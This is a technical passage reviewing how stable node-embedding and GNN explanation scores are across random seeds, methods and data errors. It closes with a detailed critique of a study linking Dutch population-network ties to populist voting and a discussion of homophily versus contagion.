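Two studies measured how much embeddings differ when only the seed changes. In the earlier one, Schumacher, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Randomness on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, trained five methods 30 times each on five real networks, always with 128 dimensions. Before comparing two runs, they removed the effect of rotation. If $Z$ and $Z'$ are the two embeddings, with one row per node, the best alignment is

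$$Q^*=\arg\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|ZQ-Z'\|_F,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. They then computed the cosine similarity between each node's two vectors.

HOPE, which factorises a matrix and uses hardly any randomness, gave nearly identical embeddings each time. The similarity between runs was 0.8 to 0.9 for LINE, SDNE and node2vec, a close relative of DeepWalk, but barely above 0 for GraphSAGE. Each node's 20 nearest neighbours changed more. Depending on the network, two runs shared between 20% and 80% of them.

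These lists can change a lot even when the embedding changes little. With LINE, SDNE and node2vec, the angle between two given nodes mostly varied by about two degrees or less. But if many nodes are almost equally close to Ana, a small shift can replace several of the closest 20. Tie rankings can change in the same way. If 40 of Ana's ties go to colleagues with nearly equal scores, small differences between runs will decide which of those ties make the top five.

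Schumacher and colleagues also trained classifiers on the embeddings. Overall performance hardly varied between runs, but the predicted class of individual nodes often changed. They measured this with the stable core, the share of nodes that get the same predicted class in every run. For AdaBoost, a classifier usually built from many small decision trees, the stable core across 30 embeddings was below 0.05 in most cases. When they trained AdaBoost repeatedly on a single embedding, its predictions hardly changed, so the variation came from the embeddings. Random forests varied about as much on a single embedding as across embeddings, so their variation came mainly from the classifier itself.

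The figure for AdaBoost somewhat overstates the problem, because a node drops out of the stable core if just one of the 30 runs disagrees, and three of the four labelled networks had 39 to 50 possible labels. Rotation may also explain part of the result, since decision trees split on one dimension at a time.

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about many people. If both classify 80 out of 100 people correctly, they may make the same 20 mistakes or 20 different ones each. With two classes, they would disagree about nobody in the first case and about 40 people in the second. Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026), in *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, therefore place the observed disagreement $m$ on a scale between these extremes:

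$$\frac{m-|q-q'|}{\min(q+q',1)-|q-q'|},$$

where $q$ and $q'$ are the two error rates. If the two models disagree about 10 people, the result is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

This newer study tested five methods with between 4 and 4,096 dimensions. It used seven real networks, with 30 runs for almost every combination, as well as artificial networks, and produced more than 150,000 embeddings. Accuracy again varied very little between runs with the same number of dimensions. Node2vec and ASNE, which also uses node features, generally became more stable with more dimensions, while GraphSAGE and VERSE often became less stable again at the high end. The number of dimensions that gave the best accuracy often didn't give the most stable results, because accuracy tends to level off while stability keeps changing.

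Predicted probabilities differed little between runs, even where the predicted class changed, because a small shift can move someone across the boundary between classes. An analysis of ties should therefore use the predicted probability rather than the class. Otherwise, a shift from 0.51 to 0.49 may seem to require a completely new explanation.

Similarity after alignment is less informative when an embedding has many dimensions, because there are more ways to rotate one set of vectors onto another. With as many dimensions as nodes, two unrelated sets of random vectors can reach an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 after alignment. Two of the seven networks had fewer than 3,000 nodes, so a high similarity at 4,096 dimensions means little for them. Nearest neighbours don't depend on the alignment, and for node2vec and ASNE they also generally became more stable with more dimensions.

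The largest real network had 51,820 nodes, while the Dutch population network has over 17 million people. On artificial networks with up to 12,800 nodes, node2vec, ASNE and VERSE generally needed more dimensions to become stable as the network grew. Settings that give stable results on a sample of the population may therefore give unstable results on the whole country. Neither study scored ties, so researchers have to measure the stability of tie scores separately.

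### Other seeds for GNNs and their explainers

A GNN trained with another seed may rely on different parts of its input. *GRAFT* (2026) selected the most important features for GNNs trained with different seeds and compared the selections using the Jaccard index. The average index was 0.90 for a GCN on the citation network Cora, but 0.11 for an attention-based model on CiteSeer, another citation network. These results are for features rather than ties, but they show that stability can vary widely with the combination of model and network.

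The explainer can add randomness of its own. *Measuring What Matters* reran eight explainers without changing the model and compared the tie scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ from two runs by

$$1-\frac12\left\|\frac{s_1}{\|s_1\|}-\frac{s_2}{\|s_2\|}\right\|.$$

For node predictions, the six deterministic methods, most of them gradient-based, scored 1.00 and GNNExplainer scored 0.96. GraphMask, which learns which messages are unnecessary to a model, scored 0.86.

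The value for GNNExplainer may be misleadingly high. Two long lists of unrelated random numbers between 0.45 and 0.55 would also score about 0.96, because all the numbers are close together. The measure can therefore be high even when the rankings are unrelated, and Di Mauro and colleagues found that restarts of GNNExplainer often gave weakly correlated rankings. Anyone interpreting a ranking should compare the rankings themselves.

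### How the embedding method weights different kinds of ties

Each of the five kinds of tie in the Dutch population network forms a separate layer. The simplest way to embed such a network is to merge the layers and let the random walks treat all ties alike. Lüken and colleagues did this in their voting study. Pial, Hafner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embeddings of Nation-Level Social Networks* that the walks then favour the layers with the most ties.

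Suppose Ana has 60 ties: 2 in her household, 8 to other relatives, 10 to neighbours and 40 to colleagues. In the merged network, a walk that reaches Ana continues to a colleague with a probability of 67% and to a household member with a probability of 3%. Pial and colleagues instead keep the walk in the layer of its previous step with a probability of 0.8. Otherwise, the walk chooses with equal probability among the layers in which the person has a tie, then picks a tie at random within that layer. If everyone had ties in the same four layers as Ana, each layer would get a quarter of all steps in the long run. When a walk at Ana chooses a layer at random, it follows each household tie with a probability of 1/8 and each colleague tie with a probability of 1/160.

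They also insert a marker for the type of each tie in a walk. A walk from A to B through a family tie and then to C through a school tie becomes A, [Family], B, [Education], C. The embedding method treats the markers like extra people, so the vectors can reflect how two people are connected.

Embeddings with markers predicted better than embeddings without them on all 13 tasks, which included income, divorce and childbirth. Their ROC AUC was 10% higher for predicting who owned a car, boat or motorcycle. The baseline without markers also stayed in its layer with a probability of 0.8, so the comparison shows the benefit of the markers but not of the layer rule. Pial and colleagues didn't score any ties.

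Still, the sampling design affects any tie score that comes from such an embedding. In the merged network, household ties account for 3% of the steps from Ana, so they have little chance to influence her vector. A low average score for household ties would partly reflect how the researchers sampled the walks. Running more seeds wouldn't reveal this, because every run would use the same sampling rule.

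### Missing and false ties

Network data contain errors. A tie missing from the data can't get a score, and its credit may go to other ties instead. The model that outputs 1 if at least one of Ana's contacts has a 1 gives the same output for all three versions of her network below, but the Shapley values differ. Eva has a 1, but Ana doesn't actually know her.

| Network | Output | Ben | Cem | Dia | Eva |
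|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | – |
| Ben's tie missing | 1 | – | 1 | 0 | – |
| False tie to Eva | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

In each of these cases, the explainer's scores are correct for the network the model received, so a researcher who looks only at the prediction cannot detect the error.

Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, looked for small edits, made by deleting or adding ties, that change an explanation as much as possible while leaving the prediction nearly the same. The study is also a chapter of Li's (2025) thesis, *Trustworthy anomaly detection for smart manufacturing*, which reports tests on seven artificial networks with planted explanations.

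An average of 3 to 7 edits per node lowered the accuracy of PGExplainer's explanations by 0.09 to 0.27, depending on the network. On one network, it fell from 0.64 to 0.38. At most 0.2% of the predicted classes changed, although the probability of the original class moved by 0.09 to 0.16. Edits designed for PGExplainer also lowered the accuracy of other explainers. In one run on the same network, GNNExplainer's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.40.

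Seven edits are a sizeable change in these networks, where nodes have about three contacts on average. A Dutch resident typically has about 61, so seven edits might matter less there. Li also measured accuracy against the explanation planted in the original network. If the model started to use one of the added ties, an explainer that correctly identified that tie would be scored as less accurate.

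Fifteen random edits had almost no effect on the explanations in six of the seven networks, but edits spread over a whole network rarely fall near the person whose prediction is being explained. When Li rewired 16 ties close to the node, accuracy fell by 0.29 to 0.60, and between 16% and 27% of the predicted classes changed. The designed edits are a worst case, which matters mainly when someone has a reason to manipulate the explanation. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024), a separate study of such attacks, uses detecting malicious users in a social network as an example.

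*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) examines GNNs that select their own explanations. When such a model receives only its own explanation as input, some ties keep their scores and others don't. The paper hypothesizes that the stable scores come from features of the two people, while the unstable ones depend on the surrounding network. If so, errors elsewhere in the data should mostly affect the unstable scores.

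Explanations can help decide which records to check first when a network is too large to check them all. In the bachelor's thesis *Beyond Spectral Graph Theory*, Arike (2024) counted how often each tie appeared in the explanations for all nodes of a citation network. Removing ties that appeared more often tended to change the model's output more, so errors in these ties are likely to distort the output most.

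A test of data errors should imitate the errors the data are likely to have. In the Dutch network, the colleague layer lists at most 100 colleagues per person, the ones who live closest, so the missing ties all belong to people with large employers. Deleting 5% of all ties at random wouldn't reproduce this pattern. A better test would rebuild the layer with a limit of 50, or with 100 randomly chosen colleagues, and then refit the model.

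### A procedure for repeating the analysis

Each part of the analysis needs its own repetition, with everything before it held fixed. Otherwise it isn't clear where a difference comes from.

| What to repeat | What stays the same | What a difference would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer | Network and trained model | The explainer is random |
| Classifier | Network and embedding | The classifier depends on its seed |
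| Embedding or GNN, new seed | Network and settings | Training can reach different solutions |
| Embedding method or settings | Network | The scores depend on a design choice |
| Network data | Method and settings | The scores depend on how the data record ties |

Ten seeds for each of two embedding methods, such as DeepWalk and LINE, are a reasonable start. They give 45 pairs of runs to compare within each method and 100 between the two. Fitting this many embeddings is possible even for a whole country, since Lüken and colleagues planned 162 DeepWalk embeddings with different settings and years.

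#### Matching the dimensions

If the scores refer to a dimension, the next step is to find the same dimension in every run. For ordinary embeddings, one can rotate each run's embedding onto the first run's before computing the scores. Pial and colleagues aligned embeddings from different years with linear regressions, which matched the target year more closely than a rotation did. But a regression can also stretch the vectors and so change the dot products that edge utility depends on, which makes a rotation safer here.

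Rotating DINE's vectors would undo the constraints that make them interpretable. A better way to compare two runs is to correlate every dimension of one with every dimension of the other across all people, then choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. This also works between two embedding methods. If a dimension's best match has a correlation of only 0.3, the dimension has no real counterpart, and its tie scores should not be treated as a finding about the network.

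Researchers often choose the dimension that best predicts the outcome. They should repeat this choice in every run and report how often they choose the matching dimension. If they choose a different one each time, the explanation depends on the seed even before they score any ties.

#### Comparing the rankings

The Kendall distance compares two complete rankings of a person's ties, but most readers look only at the top of a ranking, so the overlap between the top lists matters more. If a person has $n$ ties, two random lists of $k$ ties share $k^2/n$ of them on average. For two top-five lists from 60 ties, this is 25/60, or about 0.42. Three or more shared ties would occur by chance in only about 0.3% of cases. For a person with ten ties, random top-five lists share 2.5 on average, so the same overlap of three would mean very little. Averages over many people should therefore use each person's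 own chance level:

$$\text{adjusted overlap}=\frac{\text{shared ties}-k^2/n}{k-k^2/n}.$$

The chance-corrected overlap is 0 when two lists share as many ties as expected by chance and 1 when they are identical. If two lists of five ties have three in common, the overlap is 0.56 for a person with 60 ties and 0.2 for a person with ten.

Top-five lists from different runs can also overlap because the runs agree about a type of tie. Suppose Ana lives with three people and every run ranks them at the top, while the order of her other 57 ties is random. Two top-five lists then share 3.07 ties on average, although the runs agree only that the household comes first. A test for this is to draw random lists with the same number of household, family and colleague ties as the real ones. If the real lists overlap no more than the random ones, the runs support a statement about households but not about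 particular colleagues.

#### Single ties and group averages

The results for single ties and for groups of ties belong in separate parts of a report. An average over many ties can be stable when none of the individual scores are, because random differences cancel out. How well they cancel depends on whether the scores change together. If each score varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the changes of any two ties have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of an average over $n$ ties is

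$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

With $\sigma=0.05$ and 10,000 ties, the standard deviation of the group average is 0.0005 if the changes are independent and 0.016, about 30 times as large, if their correlation is 0.1. Some correlation is likely because a new seed changes the whole embedding at once. A standard error based on the number of ties would therefore be far too small. The right way to measure the uncertainty is to compute the group average in every run and report how much it varies.

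#### When the runs disagree

When two models' tie rankings disagree, the cause may be the models or the explainer. For GNNs, a cross-test can help to tell which. The test removes the ties ranked highest for model A and measures the effect on both models, then does the same with model B's ranking. If removing each model's top ties does more damage to that model than to the other, the models themselves differ, and the scores can still support a claim about one trained model but not about what any model would learn from the data. If removing A's top ties does no more damage to A than removing random ties, the explainer is the more likely problem.

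### Stable scores can be wrong

A rule that ranks Ana's contacts by age would give the same result with every seed and every model, but it would reveal nothing about the models. *GRAFT* includes such a baseline, which selects the most frequent features without using the model and reaches a perfect stability of 1.00. In *Measuring What Matters*, GraphMask's tie scores had a stability of 0.86, but removing ties in the order of these scores lowered the output faster than removing them in a random order at only 43% of the steps. The test counts equal results as failures, so this doesn't prove that the scores were worse than random, but it gives no sign that they were better.

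A model can make nearly the same wrong predictions each time it is run. In the 2020 study by Schumacher and colleagues, random forests and neural networks gave almost the same predictions on the protein network in every run, but their accuracy was below 5%.

Agreement between two embedding methods is stronger evidence than agreement between seeds, because the methods have different objectives. But both use the same records. If the data list only the 100 colleagues who live closest to a person, analyses with DeepWalk and LINE may both indicate that colleagues from the same neighbourhood matter most, but neither can show whether this is also true of the colleagues missing from the data.

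## A full case: ties and populist voting in the Dutch population network

In the Dutch parliamentary election of 22 November 2023, right-wing populist parties won 31.1% of the vote, and the Partij voor de Vrijheid (PVV) later joined the government. Lüken and colleagues asked how well a person's position in the national network predicts whether they voted for such a party, and which parts of the network hold that information. They used DeepWalk, DINE and edge utility to compute a score for every tie in the network.

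### The network and the survey

The network covers 17.4 million residents and has 1.4 billion ties from five shared contexts: neighbourhood, work, family, household and school. Some contexts are broad. A person's neighbours include people at the ten closest addresses and at up to 20 addresses within 200 metres. Family extends to cousins, and a household can be a home for the elderly, a student dormitory or a prison. School ties connect people who were enrolled in the same place and year when the network was recorded, so most 50-year-olds have none.

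The number of ties depends on how one counts them. *A Whole Population Network and Its Application for the Social Sciences* (Van der Laan, De Jonge and colleagues, 2023) also gives 1.4 billion, for 2018, while Bokányi and colleagues counted 827 million for the same year using a narrower definition of neighbours. If the larger figure counted each pair once, residents would have about 161 contacts on average, which is hard to reconcile with the median of 61 that Lüken and colleagues report. The larger figure therefore probably counts many ties twice, once from each end.

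Before fitting any embedding, the researchers merged the five layers into one network, deleted duplicate ties and added missing reverse ties, according to the record of the released data, *Network Embeddings DeepWalk DINE 2020-2022* (Lüken, Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues, 2025). A mother and child who live together therefore have a single tie, with the same weight as the tie between two strangers whose homes are 200 metres apart.

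The votes come from the LISS panel, an internet survey with a random sample of households from the population register. Participants reported which party they had voted for, and the researchers classified PVV, BBB, JA21 and FvD as right-wing populist. They linked 6,063 participants to the register, about one in every 2,900 residents, and removed 136 who were not eligible to vote. Another 13.9% of the panel had opted out or could not be linked, but losing them hardly changed the share of populist voters (17.8% before linkage, 17.9% after).

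Both shares are far below the official 31.1%. This may be partly because the official figure covers only people who voted. All the populist votes that the models learn from come from just under 1,100 people.

### How well the embeddings predict votes

Lüken and colleagues preregistered this part of the study. They planned 162 DeepWalk embeddings, which differed in the length and number of walks, the window size, the number of dimensions and the year of the network (2020, 2021 or 2022). Eleven failed for computational reasons. Adding nine LINE embeddings brought the total to 160 configurations, each in its original form and in a version transformed by DINE.

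Three kinds of classifier then predicted the votes. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, k-nearest neighbours uses the votes of the most similar people, and XGBoost combines many small decision trees. Each used the embeddings alone, personal characteristics alone, or both. The characteristics included age, income, education and survey answers on matters such as trust and optimism. Altogether this gave 2,880 models.

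The researchers tested every model on people it had not seen in training and measured its performance by the macro AUC, the unweighted average of the ROC AUCs for each class of answer against all the others. The survey answers also distinguish people who did not vote, so the macro AUC reflects more than how well a model recognises populist voters.

| Comparison | Models | Difference in macro AUC | 95% interval |
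|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings alone, against characteristics alone | All | −0.09 | −0.090 to −0.089 |
| Both together, against characteristics alone | All | −0.012 | −0.013 to −0.012 |
| Both together, against characteristics alone | Best subset | +0.011 | 0.009 to 0.012 |

The first two rows are the preregistered results, and they contradict what the researchers expected. The embeddings predicted votes better than chance but much worse than personal characteristics did, and adding them to those characteristics made the average prediction slightly worse. Lüken and colleagues attribute the loss to logistic regression and k-nearest neighbours, which could not use the embeddings effectively. In k-nearest neighbours, 32 or more extra columns can change which people count as similar, even if most of those columns are unrelated to voting.

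The third row comes from an exploratory analysis. It covers only XGBoost with 32-dimensional DeepWalk embeddings, fitted on 100 walks of length 20 per person, because these settings had performed best. In this analysis, the embeddings raised the AUC by 0.011. With two classes, that would mean ranking about one more pair in a hundred correctly.

The intervals make these differences look more certain than they are. The regression behind the intervals uses thousands of test scores, but all of them involve the same 5,927 people, so the intervals don't show how much the results would vary with another sample of voters. The gain of 0.011 may also be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same scores to choose the best settings and to compute the gain. They could avoid this by choosing the settings on one part of the panel and measuring the gain on another.

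### From the network to a score for every tie

To find out what the embeddings had captured, Lüken and colleagues took the DINE embedding from the best-scoring model, retrained the model on the whole panel, and computed SHAP values. These are Shapley values that divide the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction among the columns of a data table. A column's mean absolute SHAP value over all participants shows how strongly the model uses that column.

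With untransformed embeddings, this importance was spread almost evenly over the dimensions. After the DINE transformation, dimension 17 stood out. In the model that also used personal characteristics, it was the second most important predictor, behind trust in the government and ahead of education. Lüken and colleagues call it the "populist" dimension. The name is confusing because, on their reading, high values belong to people with a university education and are associated with fewer populist votes.

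Next they computed the edge utility of dimension 17 for every tie. This measure compares the product of two people's values on dimension 17 with their mean product on the other dimensions. It can be computed for an entire country because the computation grows only in proportion to the number of ties and dimensions, as Piaggesi and colleagues point out. Exact Shapley values over 32 dimensions would require about two billion times as many steps.

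To get from ties to people, Lüken and colleagues added up the utilities of all of a person's ties:

$$S_{17}(u)=\sum_{v\in N(u)}\mu_{17}(u,v).$$

They call this sum the edge utility strength. For the country's 342 municipalities they worked in two steps. First they averaged the utilities of all ties between municipalities $m$ and $n$, and then they added up these averages for each municipality:

$$\gamma(m,n)=\text{mean of }\mu_{17}\text{ over ties between }m\text{ and }n,\qquad Q(m)=\sum_n\gamma(m,n).$$

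### Universities, vocational schools and municipalities

Ties within universities, vocational schools and institutional households stood out most. University ties had positive scores on average and vocational-school ties had negative ones, while scores hardly differed between kinds of family tie. The sums per person were also positive on average for people with a university education and negative for people with a vocational one, but their correlation with income was only 0.08.

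The correlations were much stronger between municipalities, at about 0.6 in absolute value for income. The municipal scores were also strongly associated with the share of populist votes. The averages were most positive for ties between municipalities with larger cities, such as Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Maastricht, where populist parties did poorly. They were most negative for ties between small rural municipalities, from Drenthe in the north-east to Zeeland in the south-west, where these parties tended to do well.

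This is the best evidence in the study that dimension 17 is related to voting beyond the survey. The municipal vote shares are official results that were not used to train the models or choose the dimension.

This evidence is about places, however. Averaging over thousands of residents removes most of the differences between individuals, so correlations across municipalities can be far higher than correlations across people. Income, for example, accounts for less than 1% of the variation in scores between people but about a third of the variation between municipalities. The same could be true of votes, and we could then infer little from a high municipal correlation about how well the score identifies individual populist voters.

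### What changed with the second-best model

Because the embedding methods sample at random, Lüken and colleagues repeated the exploratory analysis with the DINE embedding from the second-best model.

| Result | Best model | Second-best model |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the selected dimension among all predictors | Second | Third |
| Average sum, university education | Positive | Positive |
| Average sum, vocational education | Negative | Negative |
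| Differences between kinds of family tie | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |
| Correlation of the sum with income | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Correlations between municipalities | About 0.6 for income | Lower overall, in a similar order |

The contrast between university and vocational education held, as did the differences between household and school ties, but the correlation with income doubled. Lüken and colleagues interpret the higher value as a sign that people with higher incomes have more important ties, but the first embedding hardly supports this. It is safer to conclude that the relation between income and these scores is weak and depends on the embedding.

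Lüken and colleagues list the settings of the second-best model in their supplement. It is probably another DeepWalk embedding, since DeepWalk performed best overall. If so, the repetition can't show whether LINE would give the same result. Two embeddings are also too few to estimate how much the results vary. The researchers already have DINE versions of all 160 embeddings, so they could repeat the analysis on dozens more and would only need to fit the final classifiers.

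### Where the votes enter

Lüken and colleagues interpret edge utility as a measure of how important a tie is for predicting populist voting, but their analysis connects edge utility to votes only indirectly.

| Step | Role of the ties | Role of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | Determine the walks | None |
| DINE | Only through the DeepWalk vectors | None |
| XGBoost | Only through the DINE vectors | Train the models and select the embedding |
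| SHAP values | Only through the DINE vectors | Select dimension 17 |
| Edge utility | List the pairs to score | Only through the selected embedding and dimension |
| Sums and averages | Decide which scores to combine | Only through the selected embedding and dimension |

The votes of almost 6,000 people thus affect the scores of 1.4 billion ties only through the choice of the embedding whose model predicted the votes best and the choice of one dimension of that embedding. The scores don't depend on how the classifier uses the dimension. For example, XGBoost's output might change only when a person's value crosses 0.3 and be the same for all values above that, but edge utility would still treat 0.4 and 0.9 differently.

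The network includes primary schools, so the tie between two seven-year-olds in the same class has an edge utility. Neither child can vote, and no model in the study predicted a vote for them. The edge utility describes how their positions in the network compare on dimension 17, so it makes no sense to call it the importance of their tie for predicting populist voting.

Edge utility is therefore not a tie score in the strict sense, because it doesn't measure how much a tie contributes to a model's output. To measure that, the researchers would have had to remove ties and refit the embedding, which they did not do for any tie or group of ties. Gradient methods can't replace this procedure, because the output of XGBoost changes in steps.

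At this scale, it is feasible to refit the embedding without each kind of tie, but not without each individual tie. Leaving out each of the five layers in turn would take five more embeddings, and a sixth could leave out only the university ties. If university ties are what makes dimension 17 informative, an embedding without them should predict votes less well and have no dimension that closely matches dimension 17. If performance stayed the same, the information would also be available from other ties, such as those between graduates who work for the same employer. Either result would be better evidence of how important university ties are for the prediction than their average utility is.

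### What the sums measure

A person's sum is the average utility of their ties multiplied by the number of ties. If two graduates both have an average utility of 0.001 per tie, the one with 150 contacts gets a sum of 0.15 and the one with 40 gets 0.04. Lüken and colleagues would describe the first as having more important ties, although their average utility is the same.

This matters for the comparison with income because Bokányi and colleagues found that people with higher incomes have more ties at every age. The gap is particularly large among the lowest incomes, partly because people without a job have no colleagues. Extra ties tend to make a positive sum larger for graduates and a negative sum more negative for people with vocational education. The number of ties could therefore raise or lower the correlation with income, and dividing each sum by the number of ties would show how much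 of the 0.08 or 0.17 remains.

The contrast between university and vocational education is less vulnerable to differences in the number of ties. Having more ties can make a sum larger or smaller but can't change its sign, so positive sums for one group and negative sums for the other must reflect a difference in the utilities themselves.

The municipal score weights ties unevenly, because each pair of municipalities contributes one average, however many ties lie behind it. Suppose half a million ties within a town have an average utility of 0.004, and the town has one tie to each of ten distant municipalities, each with a utility of −0.001. The town's score is then 0.004 − 0.010 = −0.006, so the ten ties outweigh the half million. The score also depends on how many other municipalities a town has ties with, and that number is probably higher for cities. Averaging over all of a municipality's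 ties would avoid both problems and would be a useful check on the correlations and on the contrast between cities and countryside.

### Two readings of the same sign

A negative utility for a vocational-school tie has two possible explanations. The two schoolmates may be alike in most respects and both low on dimension 17, which is consistent with a divide between two educational worlds. Or they may differ on dimension 17 but be alike on the others, in which case their tie crosses that divide.

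Positive scores are ambiguous too. Two university students may be alike in general and especially high on dimension 17, or they may have little in common apart from that dimension.

Lüken and colleagues prefer the first reading in both cases. They accept that some students who commute from another city may resemble their classmates only on dimension 17, but find this implausible for most university ties. They add that the second reading would make graduates the isolated group and people with vocational education the closely connected one. This would reverse the prediction of the mass society hypothesis, an older theory that people with few meaningful ties are more open to populism.

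They also cite the municipal results as support, but this argument is partly circular. The correlations with education and populist votes favour their reading only if residents resemble their contacts, which is the assumption in question.

A simple, direct check would be to report the average value on dimension 17 and the average difference between the two people for each kind of tie. If vocational schoolmates usually both have low values, the preferred reading is right. The average value for each level of education would also show whether the dimension separates graduates from others, without using edge utility.

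In the paper, the transformed values lie between 0 and 1, but *Network Embeddings DeepWalk DINE 2020-2022* describes them as positive or negative and centred on zero. That description may be left over from the untransformed embeddings. If it were correct, two people with strongly negative values would also get a positive utility, and both signs would have even more possible meanings.

### Five contexts with equal weight

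The merged network treats a spouse and a distant colleague alike, although a person is likely to see the spouse far more often. Lüken and colleagues consider this the most important limitation of their study. They suspect that treating these ties equally let the effects of similarity and shared surroundings mask people's influence on each other, and that this is why the embeddings overlap so much with personal characteristics.

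Merging the layers also affects the comparison of tie types. Random walks in the merged network mostly follow the numerous ties to colleagues, neighbours and large groups of students, so these ties influence the vectors most. This may partly explain the lack of differences between kinds of family tie. Pial and colleagues embedded the same country's network with walks that take the layers into account, and repeating the analysis on such an embedding would show whether the pattern depends on the merger.

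The registers have no ties from religious groups or other voluntary associations, where people choose to spend time together. The study therefore can't properly test theories of social capital, which treat networks as a source of trust and shared norms and give such groups a central role.

### Does network position add anything to education?

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Lüken and colleagues relate their results to cleavage theory, which explains voting by lasting social divisions, traditionally mainly those of class and religion. Some researchers think such divisions no longer shape voting, while others think new ones do, such as education or the contrast between city and countryside. Lüken and colleagues agree with the second group. They argue that people with the same level of education cluster together in the network, and that this clustering links education to populist voting.

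Two results support the claim that network position adds information. In the best subset, the embeddings improved predictions that already used education. Dimension 17 also ranked above education in the combined model.

The ranking is the weaker of the two. A Shapley value divides credit between columns that carry similar information, so a high rank doesn't show how much worse the model would predict without the column. The order also changed in the second-best model, where a vocational degree ranked above the selected dimension. To measure what dimension 17 adds, one would train the model with and without it while keeping education in both versions.

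The gain of 0.011 is more direct evidence, but it has several possible explanations. The education variable has only five levels, so the network may add detail within them, such as the type of course or where someone is still studying. The personal characteristics in the models do not include place of residence, but a person's location is easy to recover from their ties to neighbours. Since populist parties did better in the countryside, some of the gain may come from geography. Adding municipality and population density to the personal characteristics would show how much of the gain remains.

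The researchers present their models as a proof of concept and advise against using them to forecast elections, which also depend on events that aren't recorded in the registers. They found similar patterns when predicting trust in the government and voting in general, so the embeddings are not specific to populism.

Lüken and colleagues do see a use for embeddings in causal research, similar to that of propensity scores. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a person with a given background receives a treatment, and researchers use it to compare treated and untreated people with similar backgrounds. Embeddings could help researchers find people in similar network positions, even when nobody has measured the characteristics that led them there. This would work only to the extent that the embedding captures those characteristics. Lüken and colleagues propose this for later studies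 and did not estimate a causal effect themselves.

### Groups of ties and single ties

The finding about education is the most secure. In both embeddings, the dimension most useful for predicting populist votes separated people with university education from those with vocational education, and the municipal scores were related to official statistics in a similar order. It is therefore reasonable to claim that the structure of the network shows a divide in education and that this divide is related to populist voting.

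Ranking tie types by their importance for the prediction is harder to defend. University and vocational-school ties have distinctive utilities, but nobody has shown that the predictions depend on them. The institutional household category also combines student dormitories, homes for the elderly and prisons, whose residents differ in age and education, so an average over the category may not describe any of these groups well.

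We can conclude almost nothing about a single tie from its utility. Suppose Ana and Ben study at the same university and their tie has a high utility. Two students who had never met would get the same utility if their vectors matched Ana's and Ben's, and the tie may have had no noticeable effect on Ana's vector.

There is also no evidence that Ana's tie to Ben would keep its place among her 60 ties in another embedding, since the repetition compared only averages and correlations. Outsiders can't easily check this because Statistics Netherlands approved only aggregated results for publication, to protect privacy, and researchers who want to examine the embeddings have to apply for access to its secure environment.

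## When a tie's score is read as a cause or a social explanation

A tie can have a faithful score that recurs with every seed and embedding method even if the contact has no influence on the person. The contact's behaviour only needs to carry information about the person. A small artificial society shows how large such a score can be.

### A faithful score for a tie with no effect

Suppose a society has two equally common types of people. At every election, 80% of type A people and 20% of type B people vote. Nine in ten ties join people of the same type, and nobody influences anyone else. The data contain ties and votes but not types. Ana has one recorded contact, Ben. The task is to predict whether she will vote in this election from whether he voted in the last one.

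If Ben voted, he is probably type A. By Bayes' rule, the probability is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.8.$$

Ana has the same type as Ben with probability 0.9, so she is type A with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Her probability of voting follows from her type:

$$P(\text{Ana votes}\mid\text{Ben voted})=0.74\times0.8+0.26\times0.2=0.644.$$

If Ben did not vote, the probabilities of the two types swap:

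$$P(\text{Ana votes}\mid\text{Ben did not vote})=0.26\times0.8+0.74\times0.2=0.356.$$

In this symmetric case, the gap of 0.288 equals $h\,d^2$, where $d$ is the difference in voting between the types (0.6) and $h$ is the share of same-type ties minus the share of mixed ties (0.8). Weak homophily is enough to produce a gap. The gap would still be 0.072 if only six in ten ties joined people of the same type.

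A good model will therefore use the tie. For a person with no recorded contacts, the best prediction is 0.5, so removing Ben's tie lowers Ana's predicted probability from 0.644 to 0.5. A score of 0.144 is faithful, and other seeds should give a similar one because the association is in the data. But if a campaign persuaded 1,000 people like Ben to vote, and each had one contact like Ana, the model would predict 288 more votes among those contacts when there would actually be none.

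The predictions can even look like the effect of social pressure. If Ana has several contacts and their types depend only on hers, her probability of voting is 0.644 if she has one contact and that contact voted, 0.734 if she has two and both voted, and 0.775 if she has three and all voted. The probability rises only because each additional voter makes it more likely that she is type A.

A second society has no types. Each person copies their contact's last vote with probability 0.288 and otherwise tosses a fair coin. If Ben voted, Ana votes with probability 0.288 + 0.712 × 0.5 = 0.644, and if he didn't, with probability 0.356. For pairs like Ana and Ben, the records look the same as in the first society, so the best model and the tie score are also the same. But in this society, persuading Ben to vote raises Ana's probability of voting by 0.288.

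### Why homophily and contagion are hard to separate

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that this problem is general. It starts from the question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian may jump after Joey because Joey's example inspired him. But the two may also be friends because both like jumping off bridges, or because both like roller coasters and share a taste for thrills. Restraining Joey would tend to stop Ian from jumping only if there is some form of contagion.

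Their argument uses a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one variable directly affects another. Let $Y_j(t-1)$ be Ben's earlier behaviour, $Y_i(t)$ Ana's present behaviour, and $A_{ij}$ the tie between them. $X_i$ and $X_j$ are lasting traits that the data don't contain. The main parts of the diagram are

$$\text{contagion:}\quad Y_j(t-1)\rightarrow Y_i(t)$$

$$\text{homophily:}\quad Y_j(t-1)\leftarrow X_j\rightarrow A_{ij}\leftarrow X_i\rightarrow Y_i(t).$$

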